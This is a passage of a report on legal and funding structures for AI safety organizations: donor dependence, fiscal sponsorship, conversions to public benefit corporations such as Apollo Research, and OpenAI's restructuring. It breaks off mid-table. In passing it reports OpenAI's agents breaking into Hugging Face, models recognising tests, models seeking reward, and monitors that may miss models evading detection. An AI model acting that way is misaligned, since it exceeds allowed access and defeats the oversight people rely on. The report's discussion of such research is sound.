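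One rough estimate from 2025 put direct advocacy at about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. The share is uncertain partly because many grants are private. The estimate also excludes charities' broader policy work.

Coefficient Giving funds a good deal of policy work, though its list of 158 AI grants for 2025 doesn't show much support for lobbying. An article urging donors to support 501(c)(4)s found only three policy grants on that list, because its author had searched for the word "policy". A reader pointed out that the search had missed grants of more than $1 million to the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI governance program at Oxford, Global Shield and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author accepted the correction but noted that none of these appeared to be a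 501(c)(4).

### Money from AI companies

AI safety groups may soon have far more money, much of it from the companies they study. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

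Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It was one of two organizations OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If groups like Redwood expand on money from AI shares, a fall in those shares could force many groups to cut back at the same time. These groups may also hesitate to recommend rules that would make their donors poorer.

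That dependence is mostly in the future. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Tuna and Moskovitz, whose fortune came largely from Facebook. But it already has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy in 2024, is married to Anthropic's president.

Critics disagree about whether money from funders with connections to AI companies produces too much alarm about AI or too little. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questions the independence of organizations that warn about AI while receiving support from Anthropic's allies. Other critics suspect that funders with such connections are too gentle with AI companies and therefore avoid paying for political pressure.

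Defenders reply that Moskovitz is giving away most of his wealth and has no obvious need to protect an investment. They think funders who trust AI companies to behave responsibly may sincerely believe it is too early to lobby against them. That is plausible, but a sincere funder can still prefer grantees who share that trust. Outsiders can test for any resulting bias more easily in an evaluator than in a lobbying group, because they can check whether the evaluator's published results favor Anthropic's models over its competitors'.

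The tax rules do little about the problem. An Anthropic employee can give shares to a charity that tests Anthropic's models and deduct their full value, and the charity doesn't have to tell the public who gave them. A charity that wants to avoid the suspicion has to set its own policy. It could publish its donors' names, limit how much it takes from employees of any one developer, or refuse their gifts, as METR does. If Berger's projection is right, METR's policy will become much more expensive to keep.

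## Starting inside a fiscal sponsor

A new group can start work before it has its own tax exemption by operating under a fiscal sponsor. This suits small and temporary research projects. The example group, with 20 staff and a bill to promote, should probably stay no more than about a year, because the sponsor's fee could exceed $500,000 a year and the sponsor would make the final decisions about lobbying.

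### The two common arrangements

*The Models* summarizes the arrangements described in the standard handbook on fiscal sponsorship, by the lawyers Gregory Colvin and Stephanie Petit. Most sponsors use one of two arrangements, which lawyers call Model A and Model C.

Under Model A, the project is a program of the sponsor, much like a department, and has no legal existence of its own. The sponsor employs the staff, signs the contracts, pays the bills and carries the liability. It may also own what the staff produce. Under the terms in Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), a project's intellectual property belongs to the sponsor unless a written agreement provides otherwise.

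Under Model C, the project belongs to a separate organization that isn't a charity. The sponsor raises money for the project's charitable purpose and grants it to that organization, which hires its own staff and signs its own contracts. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) sponsors science and technology policy projects this way and lets each project keep its work when its term ends.

| | Model A | Model C |
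|---|---|---|
| Who signs contracts | The sponsor | The separate organization |
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The separate organization |
| Who holds intellectual property | The sponsor, unless the agreement differs | Usually the separate organization |
| Who carries liability | The sponsor | Mainly the separate organization |
| Who can say no | The sponsor, to any activity | The sponsor, by withholding grants |

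Founders can't negotiate away the sponsor's veto, because donors' tax deductions depend on it. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026) explains that a gift may not be deductible if the charity receiving it just passes it on to someone who isn't tax-exempt. The charity must keep "control and discretion" over the money. Petit's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* also says that the sponsor is in charge.

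In practice, many sponsors rarely interfere. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that has sponsored several AI safety groups, tells founders that they keep their autonomy and decision-making authority. That fairly describes daily work, but the think tank's board is still responsible for what the projects do.

Funders often write these grants incorrectly. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* warns that the grantee must be the sponsor, even if the project's name is better known. With Model C, a foundation can restrict its grant to the project's purpose, but it shouldn't require the sponsor to pass the money on. If it does, the grant may count as a grant to a non-charity, and the foundation may owe a penalty tax for not supervising it. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* adds that the project's leaders have to raise money as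 agents of the sponsor, not for their own organization.

A less common arrangement, Model L, places the project in an LLC that the sponsor owns. The LLC can receive deductible gifts in its own name, and it protects the sponsor from liability for what the project does. A cautious sponsor might accept an outspoken project under Model L that it would refuse under Model A.

### What sponsors charge

Three sponsors of AI safety work publish their fees. The last column shows how many staff each fee would pay for at the example group's average cost of $200,000 per person.

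| Sponsor | Published fee | Fee on $4 million a year | Equivalent in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | $200,000–$400,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $280,000 | 1.4 |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically 14% and up | $560,000 | 2.8 |

Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists running hiring rounds, applying for visas and planning events, besides the usual payroll, accounting and tax filings. These services could save a founder with no operations staff months of work. The example group is large enough to hire its own operations manager and accountant, so a 14% fee looks expensive and 7% roughly fair. It should ask for a discount, since Ashgro and Rethink Priorities both adjust their fees to a project's size and complexity.

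The group would also be unusually big for a sponsored project. In Ashgro's *FAQs*, the typical candidates are an independent researcher with a grant and the leader of a new five-person policy organization. Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024 and expected them to spend a total of $6.45 million, an average of about $920,000 each. The example group spends more than four times that average.

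Founders can't count on finding a sponsor, either. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects. Convergence Analysis also takes a limited number of projects, and only those that spend at least $100,000 a year. It does promise an answer within two weeks of the first call.

### Sharing a lobbying allowance

A Model A project's lobbying spending counts toward its sponsor's limit, which all the sponsor's projects share. Suppose a sponsor that uses the expenditure test spends $20 million a year, including the example group's $4 million. Under the formula, the sponsor can spend up to $1 million on lobbying. If the sponsor divides this in proportion to each project's spending, the group gets $200,000, of which up to $50,000 can go to grassroots lobbying. As an independent charity, the group could spend up to $350,000 on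 lobbying, including up to $87,500 on grassroots lobbying.

The group could also benefit from sharing the sponsor's lobbying limit. If the other projects do only research, the sponsor could let the group use most of the $1 million. The group could then spend $600,000 a year on the disclosure bill without setting up an affiliate, provided it kept grassroots lobbying within the sponsor's $250,000 limit. Probably few sponsors would agree to this, because a mistake by one project could make all the projects lose their tax exemption.

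The sponsor also decides what it counts as lobbying. Ashgro gives "publishing a paper in support of proposed AI Safety legislation" as an example of work it has to limit. Under the expenditure test, merely publishing such a paper isn't lobbying. Ashgro may be cautious, or it may be using the vaguer default test. A founder should ask which test a sponsor uses, how much of the allowance other projects have already claimed, and who approves a statement about a bill.

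Model C leaves more room for advocacy. The sponsor usually restricts its grants to specific charitable work, but the sponsored organization is a separate entity and can lobby with money it raises elsewhere. It could even be a 501(c)(4), with the sponsor paying for its published studies and other donors paying for its lobbyists. One donor to the Center for AI Policy was holding back a gift until the IRS approved the center's new charity. A willing sponsor could have accepted that gift.

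### Policy work under a sponsor

A sponsored group can still work on policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a project of Rethink Priorities and accountable to its board. In May 2026, as the White House considered executive action on the national security risks of AI, IAPS published proposals for what the government should do. Such advice generally doesn't count as lobbying, so a sponsor can allow a lot of it.

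Epoch AI launched with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, according to *Announcing Epoch*, and became an independent charity with its own board in early 2025. It still doesn't lobby or recommend policies, although it will point out a policy's consequences. Epoch AI presents this as a choice that helps people trust its data. The sponsored group in this pair makes policy recommendations while Epoch AI, now independent, doesn't, so their missions explain the difference better than their legal forms do.

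### Effective Ventures

The risks of sharing a legal entity became clear at Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States. In 2022 it housed about a dozen projects, including the careers service 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact. It had received money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November and turned out to have committed fraud.

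*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) is an account by Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023. The projects' combined budgets exceeded $100 million, but in mid-2022 the two charities had one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered only the British side. Some projects had spent money that FTX had promised but never sent, so they were actually spending Effective Ventures' unrestricted funds.

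After the collapse, Effective Ventures required staff at every project to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. It relaxed the policy in February 2023, but some staff were confused or frightened and stayed quiet anyway. Robinson explains that one project's statement could expose all of them to a lawsuit, including those that didn't want to discuss FTX. He thinks the policy seriously damaged trust, but remains unsure whether it was a mistake.

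The restrictions concerned FTX, not AI policy, but a sponsor could apply the same reasoning to an evaluator that wanted to accuse an AI company of hiding a safety problem. If the company threatened to sue, the sponsor would be the target, and its other projects would gain nothing from the dispute.

Effective Ventures also began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and kept a central list of people whose money no project could accept. As a result, at least one project decided not to approach a donor. A sponsor can therefore veto a project's sources of funding, which matters in a field with so few large donors.

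In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* announced that the charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The money came from FTX's own gifts and from donors who had agreed to that use, so the projects kept their other donations. An outside law firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The projects still spent a year under Effective Ventures' legal and financial restrictions.

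The same announcement said that all the projects would leave. Most of them wanted to, and Robinson adds that they differed in how much risk they would accept, which had made it hard to set common policies. Board members also had too little time for each project. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, left the following August. 80,000 Hours finished leaving about 17 months after the announcement (80,000 Hours, 2025). It now has a British charity that takes donations and owns its intellectual property, and a separate nonprofit company that runs its services.

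80,000 Hours expected more control over its systems and staff benefits but no change to its programs. That suggests the sponsor hadn't restricted its work much in normal times. Robinson still sees a need for fiscal sponsors, though he would prefer a new one to a reformed Effective Ventures.

### Possible new federal rules

Sponsors may soon have to disclose more about their projects. Neither the tax code nor Treasury regulations define fiscal sponsorship, and a sponsor's annual return reveals little about the arrangement. The Treasury announced in April 2026 that it would change this. Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026) reports fears that the extra paperwork will also discourage lawful sponsorships.

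A bill in Congress would go further by making sponsors report each arrangement, including the amounts involved, and taxing a sponsor 20% of any money it passed on as a mere conduit. *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026), from Rep. Lloyd Smucker's office, reports that the committee approved the bill 23 to 15 in July. Nonprofit leaders have asked legislators to withdraw it, according to Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026). If the bill became law, sponsors would have more reason to use their vetoes, and a project could no longer expect its budget to stay private.

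### Exit terms to settle at the start

A project has the most bargaining power before it signs. When the charity Hive was deciding whether to spin out a project, operations professionals told it that leaving gets harder the longer a project stays. Sometimes the sponsor ends the arrangement, as Rethink Charity did when it closed its whole sponsorship program in 2022.

The agreement should let either side end the arrangement with a few months' notice, and it should cover at least these five things:

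- **Name.** Under Model A, the project's name may legally be a trade name of the sponsor. The group should have the right to take it, along with the website and mailing lists.
- **Data.** The group needs its test results and research records. An AI company that shared confidential data under a contract with the sponsor may have to approve the transfer.
- **Code.** The sponsor should agree to transfer software and other intellectual property to a new charity without charge. A company would have to pay fair value, as Apollo Research (2026) did when it left its sponsor.
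- **Staff.** The new organization will have to hire everyone again and match their benefits. Employees whose visas depend on the sponsor need time to arrange new ones.
- **Unspent grants.** The sponsor should transfer what remains, after paying the project's bills, to a new public charity with the same purpose. Funders may need to consent if they restricted their grants.

Nonprofit Law Blog advises funders to check that the agreement includes exit rights, so a large funder may be willing to press a reluctant sponsor to include them.

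### Choosing when to leave

Sponsorship is a good choice for a researcher with a two-year grant, or for a small team that isn't sure it will last. It also works for a policy institute that publishes analysis and rarely asks legislators for anything. A group should plan to leave once it can afford its own operations staff. Epoch AI was close to the example group's size when it left. In its first year of independence, it had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million (Epoch AI, 2026). A 14% fee on that spending would have been $700,000.

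The main danger for an advocacy group is delay. A legislator may need an answer on an amendment the same afternoon, and a sponsor that has to consult its lawyer can't give one that quickly. The example group could avoid this by dividing its work from the start. It could run the model testing inside a sponsor while the IRS considers its application for charity status, and campaign for the disclosure bill through a separate 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to wait for IRS approval. The campaign could then speak without the sponsor's permission, though it would need its own donors.

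## Running safety research as an LLC or public benefit corporation

A safety group organized as a company can take investors' money, give its staff shares, sell private work to AI developers and lobby without a tax-law limit. But donors can't deduct gifts to it, and foundation grants are much harder to get. This trade makes sense for a group whose customers will pay for most of its work. It probably doesn't suit the example group, which relies mainly on gifts.

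### What a company gains and loses

A charity can't sell shares to investors or offer them to staff, and it competes for researchers with AI developers that pay very well. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities in 2023. Its appeal to donors that year, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put salaries at the leading developers at 2 to 10 times Apollo's. Apollo Research (2024) later reported that some of the people it wanted to hire had gone to industry because it couldn't match the pay or make firm offers quickly enough.

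A company can also sell services that would endanger a charity's exemption. It can test a model for a single developer and keep the results secret, as long as it pays tax on its profit.

An LLC or public benefit corporation may lobby as much as it likes, but it can't deduct the cost. Suppose the example group were a company that earned $4 million from clients and spent all of it, including $350,000 on lobbying for the disclosure law. It would break even, but the IRS would tax it as if it had made a $350,000 profit. At the federal rate of 21%, it would owe $73,500. If it had lost money that year, it might owe nothing, but it would have a smaller loss to deduct from later profits.

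As a charity, the group could spend the same $350,000 without paying tax. A company is better off only above that limit, because it can keep paying the 21% tax indefinitely and has no tax exemption to lose.

The main drawback of running safety research as an LLC or public benefit corporation is losing donors. They would get no tax deduction, and most people with $1 million to put into a company would want shares in return.

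### Delaware's rules for a public benefit corporation

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* leaves most decisions to the directors and shareholders. The founders name at least one specific public benefit in the certificate of incorporation, the charter they file with the state. The benefit can be a good effect on people other than the shareholders, or a reduction in a bad one. "Reducing the risk of AI accidents" would qualify. A group that wanted to protect its research could specifically name the publication of safety findings.

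The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of everyone the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The law doesn't rank them. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. A board would almost certainly meet this standard whether it closed an unprofitable research program to finish a product or did the opposite.

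At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an overall assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

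Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. The directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. If a PBC that tested AI models stopped publishing its findings, neither the public nor the donors who paid for its early work would have a claim. In a young company, the only people who could sue would be founders, staff and investors, all of whom might profit from the change.

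Shareholders can also drop the status if the board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. This was harder before 2020, when Delaware removed its special vote requirement and the appraisal rights that let objecting shareholders demand cash for their shares. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that the earlier law had a section on both. Founders who want the status to last can write a higher voting threshold into the charter.

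Public benefit corporation (PBC) status probably changes little in practice. Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they plausibly think it will help the business in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. A PBC's directors can be more open about putting safety first, but nobody can force them to put it first.

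### What an LLC can promise instead

Weiss explains that an LLC's owners can use their agreement to expand, restrict or remove the managers' duties. Delaware law requires them to keep only the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from cheating the other out of the bargain they made. An agreement could require managers to publish every safety evaluation within 90 days, or ban work that makes models more capable. It could also free the managers from any duty to the mission.

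Owners can usually rewrite their own promises in private, so a promise to publish is much stronger if the agreement can't change without the consent of someone who has no money in the company.

Investors in startups generally expect a Delaware corporation, partly for tax reasons and partly because standard documents keep legal costs down. An LLC with several owners normally passes its profits through to them for tax purposes, so they would pay the tax on nondeductible lobbying expenses at their own rates. At the top individual rate of 37%, the tax on $350,000 of lobbying expenses would be $129,500. An LLC is better suited to a small consultancy, or to a funder like Coefficient Giving that doesn't need investors, than to a group hoping to raise venture capital.

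### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo intended almost from the start to become a company. In its 2023 appeal, it told donors that it planned to become a PBC within a year and might take private investment if evaluations looked profitable and donations fell short. Marcus Abramovitch, who supported the grant, commented that he would prefer a nonprofit to a company selling audits and red-teaming.

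Charitable money paid for much of Apollo Research's early work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a $1,535,480 grant in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research general support* records a later grant of $2,178,700. Apollo also had some commercial income, including a contract with Britain's AI Safety Institute to build tests for deception.

For a while, Apollo Research seemed to be heading toward independence as a charity. Its *18-month update* (2024) announced that a new foundation had gained nonprofit status in the United States and that Apollo would leave its sponsor the next quarter. Apollo had enough money for about nine months and was looking for funders who would commit at least $1 million a year. Its leaders were still spending much of their time on fundraising.

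It left in January 2026, a year later than planned, and became a PBC instead. Apollo Research gave three reasons:

- AI companies increasingly wanted its research and evaluations, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand.
- Safety research and tools needed to grow much larger, which would be easier with a company.
- It expected safety for advanced AI to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

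The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, the company's first outside investment. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted, but Apollo didn't announce the amount.

Apollo set up a separate product team so that its researchers could keep doing research. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". Directors in these seats must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a mandate to put the mission above other considerations. The first mission-seat director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been an official adviser to Apollo since at least April 2024.

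Apollo's board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote Kokotajlo, the mission director. Adding a second mission director when the board reaches six would keep the mission directors' share of seats at one-third. A mission director can still object, demand reasons or resign in public, which could embarrass a company whose business depends on trust. The mission directors' independence depends on who can appoint and remove them, which Apollo's announcement doesn't cover.

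### Paying the charity a fair price

Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property the new company wanted, then bought it from the nonprofit at the appraised price. The nonprofit would spend its remaining money on its mission, for example by supporting research on evaluations, but Apollo hadn't yet settled the details.

A charity's assets must stay charitable, so a company that needs them has to buy them from the charity, even if the same people run both. Delaware law also doesn't allow a nonprofit nonstock corporation, the usual form for a charity, to merge with a PBC.

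Suppose the example group's founders start and control a company, and the charity sells it testing software worth $800,000 for $300,000. The $500,000 difference is an excess benefit to insiders. The first tax on it is $125,000, and another $1 million follows if they don't correct the sale in time. The founders can protect themselves by leaving the decision to directors with no stake in the company. If those directors approve the price in advance, rely on a proper valuation and record their reasons, the IRS has to show that the price was unfair.

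The price also depends on how much the charity has already published. Anyone can use its papers and open code, so a buyer pays mainly for private software, unreleased tests and data. A research charity is supposed to share nearly all of its code and methods on equal terms, so it shouldn't have much to sell. A very high valuation might lead the IRS to ask why the charity had kept so much unpublished. Employees are free to change jobs, so they can take their knowledge, which may be worth more than the software, to the company without a sale.

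### Luthien's faster route

Luthien, a startup working on safety for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision), announced a similar move in 2026. Its reasons were more immediate than Apollo's. It had a place in Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup program that accepts only for-profit companies. It was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible, and it found grants too slow for such a fast-changing market.

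Luthien spoke to each existing funder and dealt with their grants case by case. It didn't buy intellectual property from its nonprofit because the founders had assigned their work directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. That is much simpler than a valuation, but it works only if the founders owned the work, which they wouldn't have if the nonprofit had paid for it or held the rights.

Luthien's safeguards rely on its founders. Its charter allows for a director chosen by an outside "Mission Guardian", but the company has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Each of the founders' shares carries seven votes, so together they can outvote everyone else until they own less than one-eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors as long as the founders care about it, but it doesn't help if the founders change their minds, which is when an independent director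 would be most useful.

### What Apollo published and sold before and after

Apollo Research's record is the best available test of what happens to research after a conversion, although it covers less than a year. The comparison draws on Apollo's *Scheming research*, *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) and *From Research to Product*.

| Work | Before the conversion | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
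| Evaluations of new models | Ten releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 to December 2025 | Six releases by July 2026, including one from Meta |
| Research on scheming | Studies of scheming in leading models and of training against it | A study of models that seek reward instead of doing what users want |
| Interpretability | Several papers, the last in early 2025 | Not among the research areas in the May 2026 update |
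| Monitoring | No product | Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, with published research on monitoring |
| Policy | Advice to governments, including meetings with congressional staff | A Washington office and testimony to the Senate |
| Paid work | Contracts with governments and AI companies | Watcher for businesses, alongside work with AI companies |

Apollo kept evaluating models, and some of its findings were awkward for developers. It found that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026 it published evidence that the kind of training developers use in their products makes models seek reward more. Outsiders can't see what Apollo chose not to publish, but a company afraid of offending customers would probably have published less of this.

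Apollo's clearest loss is its interpretability research. In 2024, it hoped to become the main interpretability group outside the AI companies. That work had disappeared from its list of papers well before the conversion, so the change of legal form can't have caused the loss.

By May 2026, Apollo had also made evaluations its second research priority, behind the basic science of why models scheme. It argued that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. If customers were setting the research agenda, evaluations would probably come first, since developers are more willing to pay for them than for basic science.

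The market has changed Apollo's work most obviously in monitoring. In February 2026, Apollo launched Watcher, which checks each action a coding agent takes and can block dangerous ones before they happen. Apollo later offered a free version that anyone could install. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the announcement of that version, is mostly about leaked passwords and deleted projects and barely mentions scheming by highly capable models, the problem Apollo was founded to study.

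### Whether customers pull research off course

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, takes this worry seriously in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), where he calls it "getting pulled sideways". In his examples, a company that sells safety tests might find that developers will pay more for capability tests or training environments. Or it might find that AI developers are too small a market and start building ordinary tools for other businesses. Founders can easily justify the profitable choice by arguing that it will help safety later.

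Watcher is partly a tool for ordinary businesses, though it is not a capability test or a training environment. Its value for long-term safety depends on whether the methods that catch a careless coding agent today will also help catch a deceptive one later, which Hobbhahn calls transfer. He thinks transfer is likely for monitoring but admits that nobody has verified it in practice. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of serious failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Those figures suggest that the product is useful, but they don't show that it would catch a more capable model trying to avoid detection.

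Hobbhahn's main reply is that safety research needs scale, because AI systems will increasingly do it themselves. He expects that a group could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks investors can supply that money faster than donors can. Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, add that venture capital is less concentrated than philanthropy, so a company that loses one investor can look for another. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025.

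Hobbhahn's argument is stronger for $100 million than for $10 million, because Redwood Research's $36 million grant shows that donors can already pay for the lower part of his range. Nonprofit status also doesn't prevent a group from building good tools. Hobbhahn praises Inspect and Docent, two tools from outside the for-profit sector for testing and observing AI agents. He also thinks theoretical research and most policy work should stay out of companies, or at least be done by teams that don't have to make a profit.

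Investors could put more pressure on Apollo later than they have so far. Startups raise money in stages, and Weiss describes how an investor can demand changes as the cash runs out. In his example, a product is worth 5 to society now and would be worth 15 with an extra safety feature, but the investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately. A director who cares only about society will agree, because 5 is better than nothing. Apollo's mission director could first face this choice when the company needs a second round of investment, especially if Watcher hasn't sold well.

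PBC status is unlikely to help much at that point. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's essay, someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, wrote that no investor had seemed to care about its PBC status during its seed round. That should reassure founders who worry that the status will scare investors away, but it also suggests that investors don't expect it to stop them from getting what they want.

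Some critics object to the product even if Apollo sticks to its safety mission. Companies may be avoiding AI agents because the agents are unreliable, so a good monitor could make AI more profitable and speed up its development. Hobbhahn accepts that monitors may make AI more useful to businesses, but he thinks they are unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at AI companies already work on full time. His argument is reasonable for one small company, but less so for a whole industry of such companies.

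Others think safety companies nearly always abandon their mission. A defender of startups answered that the few examples don't establish a pattern, and that Anthropic, the strongest example, has both accelerated AI and used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Apollo's first months give some reason for optimism, since it continued its research and kept publishing unwelcome results. In October 2026 it also began moving from testing developers' monitoring tools to embedded evaluations, in which its staff work inside a developer with much deeper access. But its investors are still new and sympathetic, and it hasn't yet had to choose publicly between a research program and a large contract.

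### How foundations can still pay

A group that converts to a company can still get some foundation money. Apollo expects philanthropy to keep paying for part of its policy work and research. A foundation can fund a company in two ways without paying a penalty tax.

The first is a restricted grant. The foundation pays for a specific charitable project, such as a published study of scheming, and supervises the spending as it would for a 501(c)(4). The company has to keep the money in a separate fund and can't use it for lobbying. A grant like this could pay for research on how to monitor AI agents, but not for Watcher's sales staff. Any benefit to the company's shareholders must be incidental.

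The second is a program-related investment, usually a low-interest loan or a purchase of shares. The foundation's main purpose in making the investment must be charitable, and making money can't be a significant purpose. For example, a foundation might lend a company $1 million at 2% interest to build a set of safety tests that anyone can use for free. If a bank would charge 10%, the company saves $80,000 a year. The loan counts toward the amount the foundation must distribute each year, and when the company repays it, the foundation must give that money out again.

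A foundation may have trouble qualifying its stake in a popular startup as a program-related investment, because the IRS considers whether investors seeking only profit would have accepted the same terms. If a seed round is oversubscribed, a foundation that buys shares at the same price as other investors will find it hard to argue that its purpose was charitable. It could still buy the shares as an ordinary endowment investment, as long as the risk is prudent.

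### What this means for the example group

Suppose AI developers pay $1 million of the group's $4 million budget and donors give the other $3 million. If the whole group became a company, it would have to replace most of the donors' money every year. A $6 million investment would cover the loss for two years. After that, the group would need either enough customers to survive or another round of funding from investors, who would by then have a great deal of influence.

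The organization would do better to keep its published research in the charity and set up a separate company for private testing once demand justifies the legal costs. The charity could own the company and generally receive its dividends tax-free. The company could also lobby with its own profits, although $45,000 a year from private testing would pay for only a small campaign.

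## Nonprofit control, capped profits and trusts at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a separate body power over the company's board: a charity at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. In the clearest result so far, a committee of OpenAI's charity formally asked for two model releases to be delayed. Neither body is known to have overruled determined executives without the decision later being reversed, so a group that tests these companies' models shouldn't count on either to do so.

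### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A charity can't sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing.

OpenAI (2019) announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published principles, came before their own returns. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

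First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Under a cap of eight times the investment, $10 million could return no more than $80 million. OpenAI later changed the terms so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten such increases, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times. The caps were set by contract rather than by statute, so changing the contracts could change the caps.

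### What the nonprofit gave up and received

OpenAI ended the caps on October 28, 2025, when it turned the capped company, by then an LLC, into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. All the owners now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the other 47%.

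The Foundation exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for a fixed share of the whole. As a simplified example, suppose investors and employees had capped claims totaling $1 trillion, and the company had to pay them in full before the nonprofit received anything.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
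| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the Foundation is better off at valuations below about $1.35 trillion and worse off above that. Valuations that high are now plausible, since Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

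The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. The warrant narrows the gap at very high valuations, but OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

Some critics thought the Foundation got too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares. The caps mattered most if AGI produced enormous profits, the outcome OpenAI had designed them for.

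In return, the Foundation has wealth it can spend now. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026 and counted this as a benefit of the restructuring. It viewed the Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year less favorably, since that is about 0.5% of the stake and a private foundation would have to distribute around 5%.

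### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Because the nonprofit's assets were charitable, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. After she and California's Rob Bonta pressed the company, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

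The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain reviewed each one in September 2026. The group is not neutral, as its members include Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

| Condition | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
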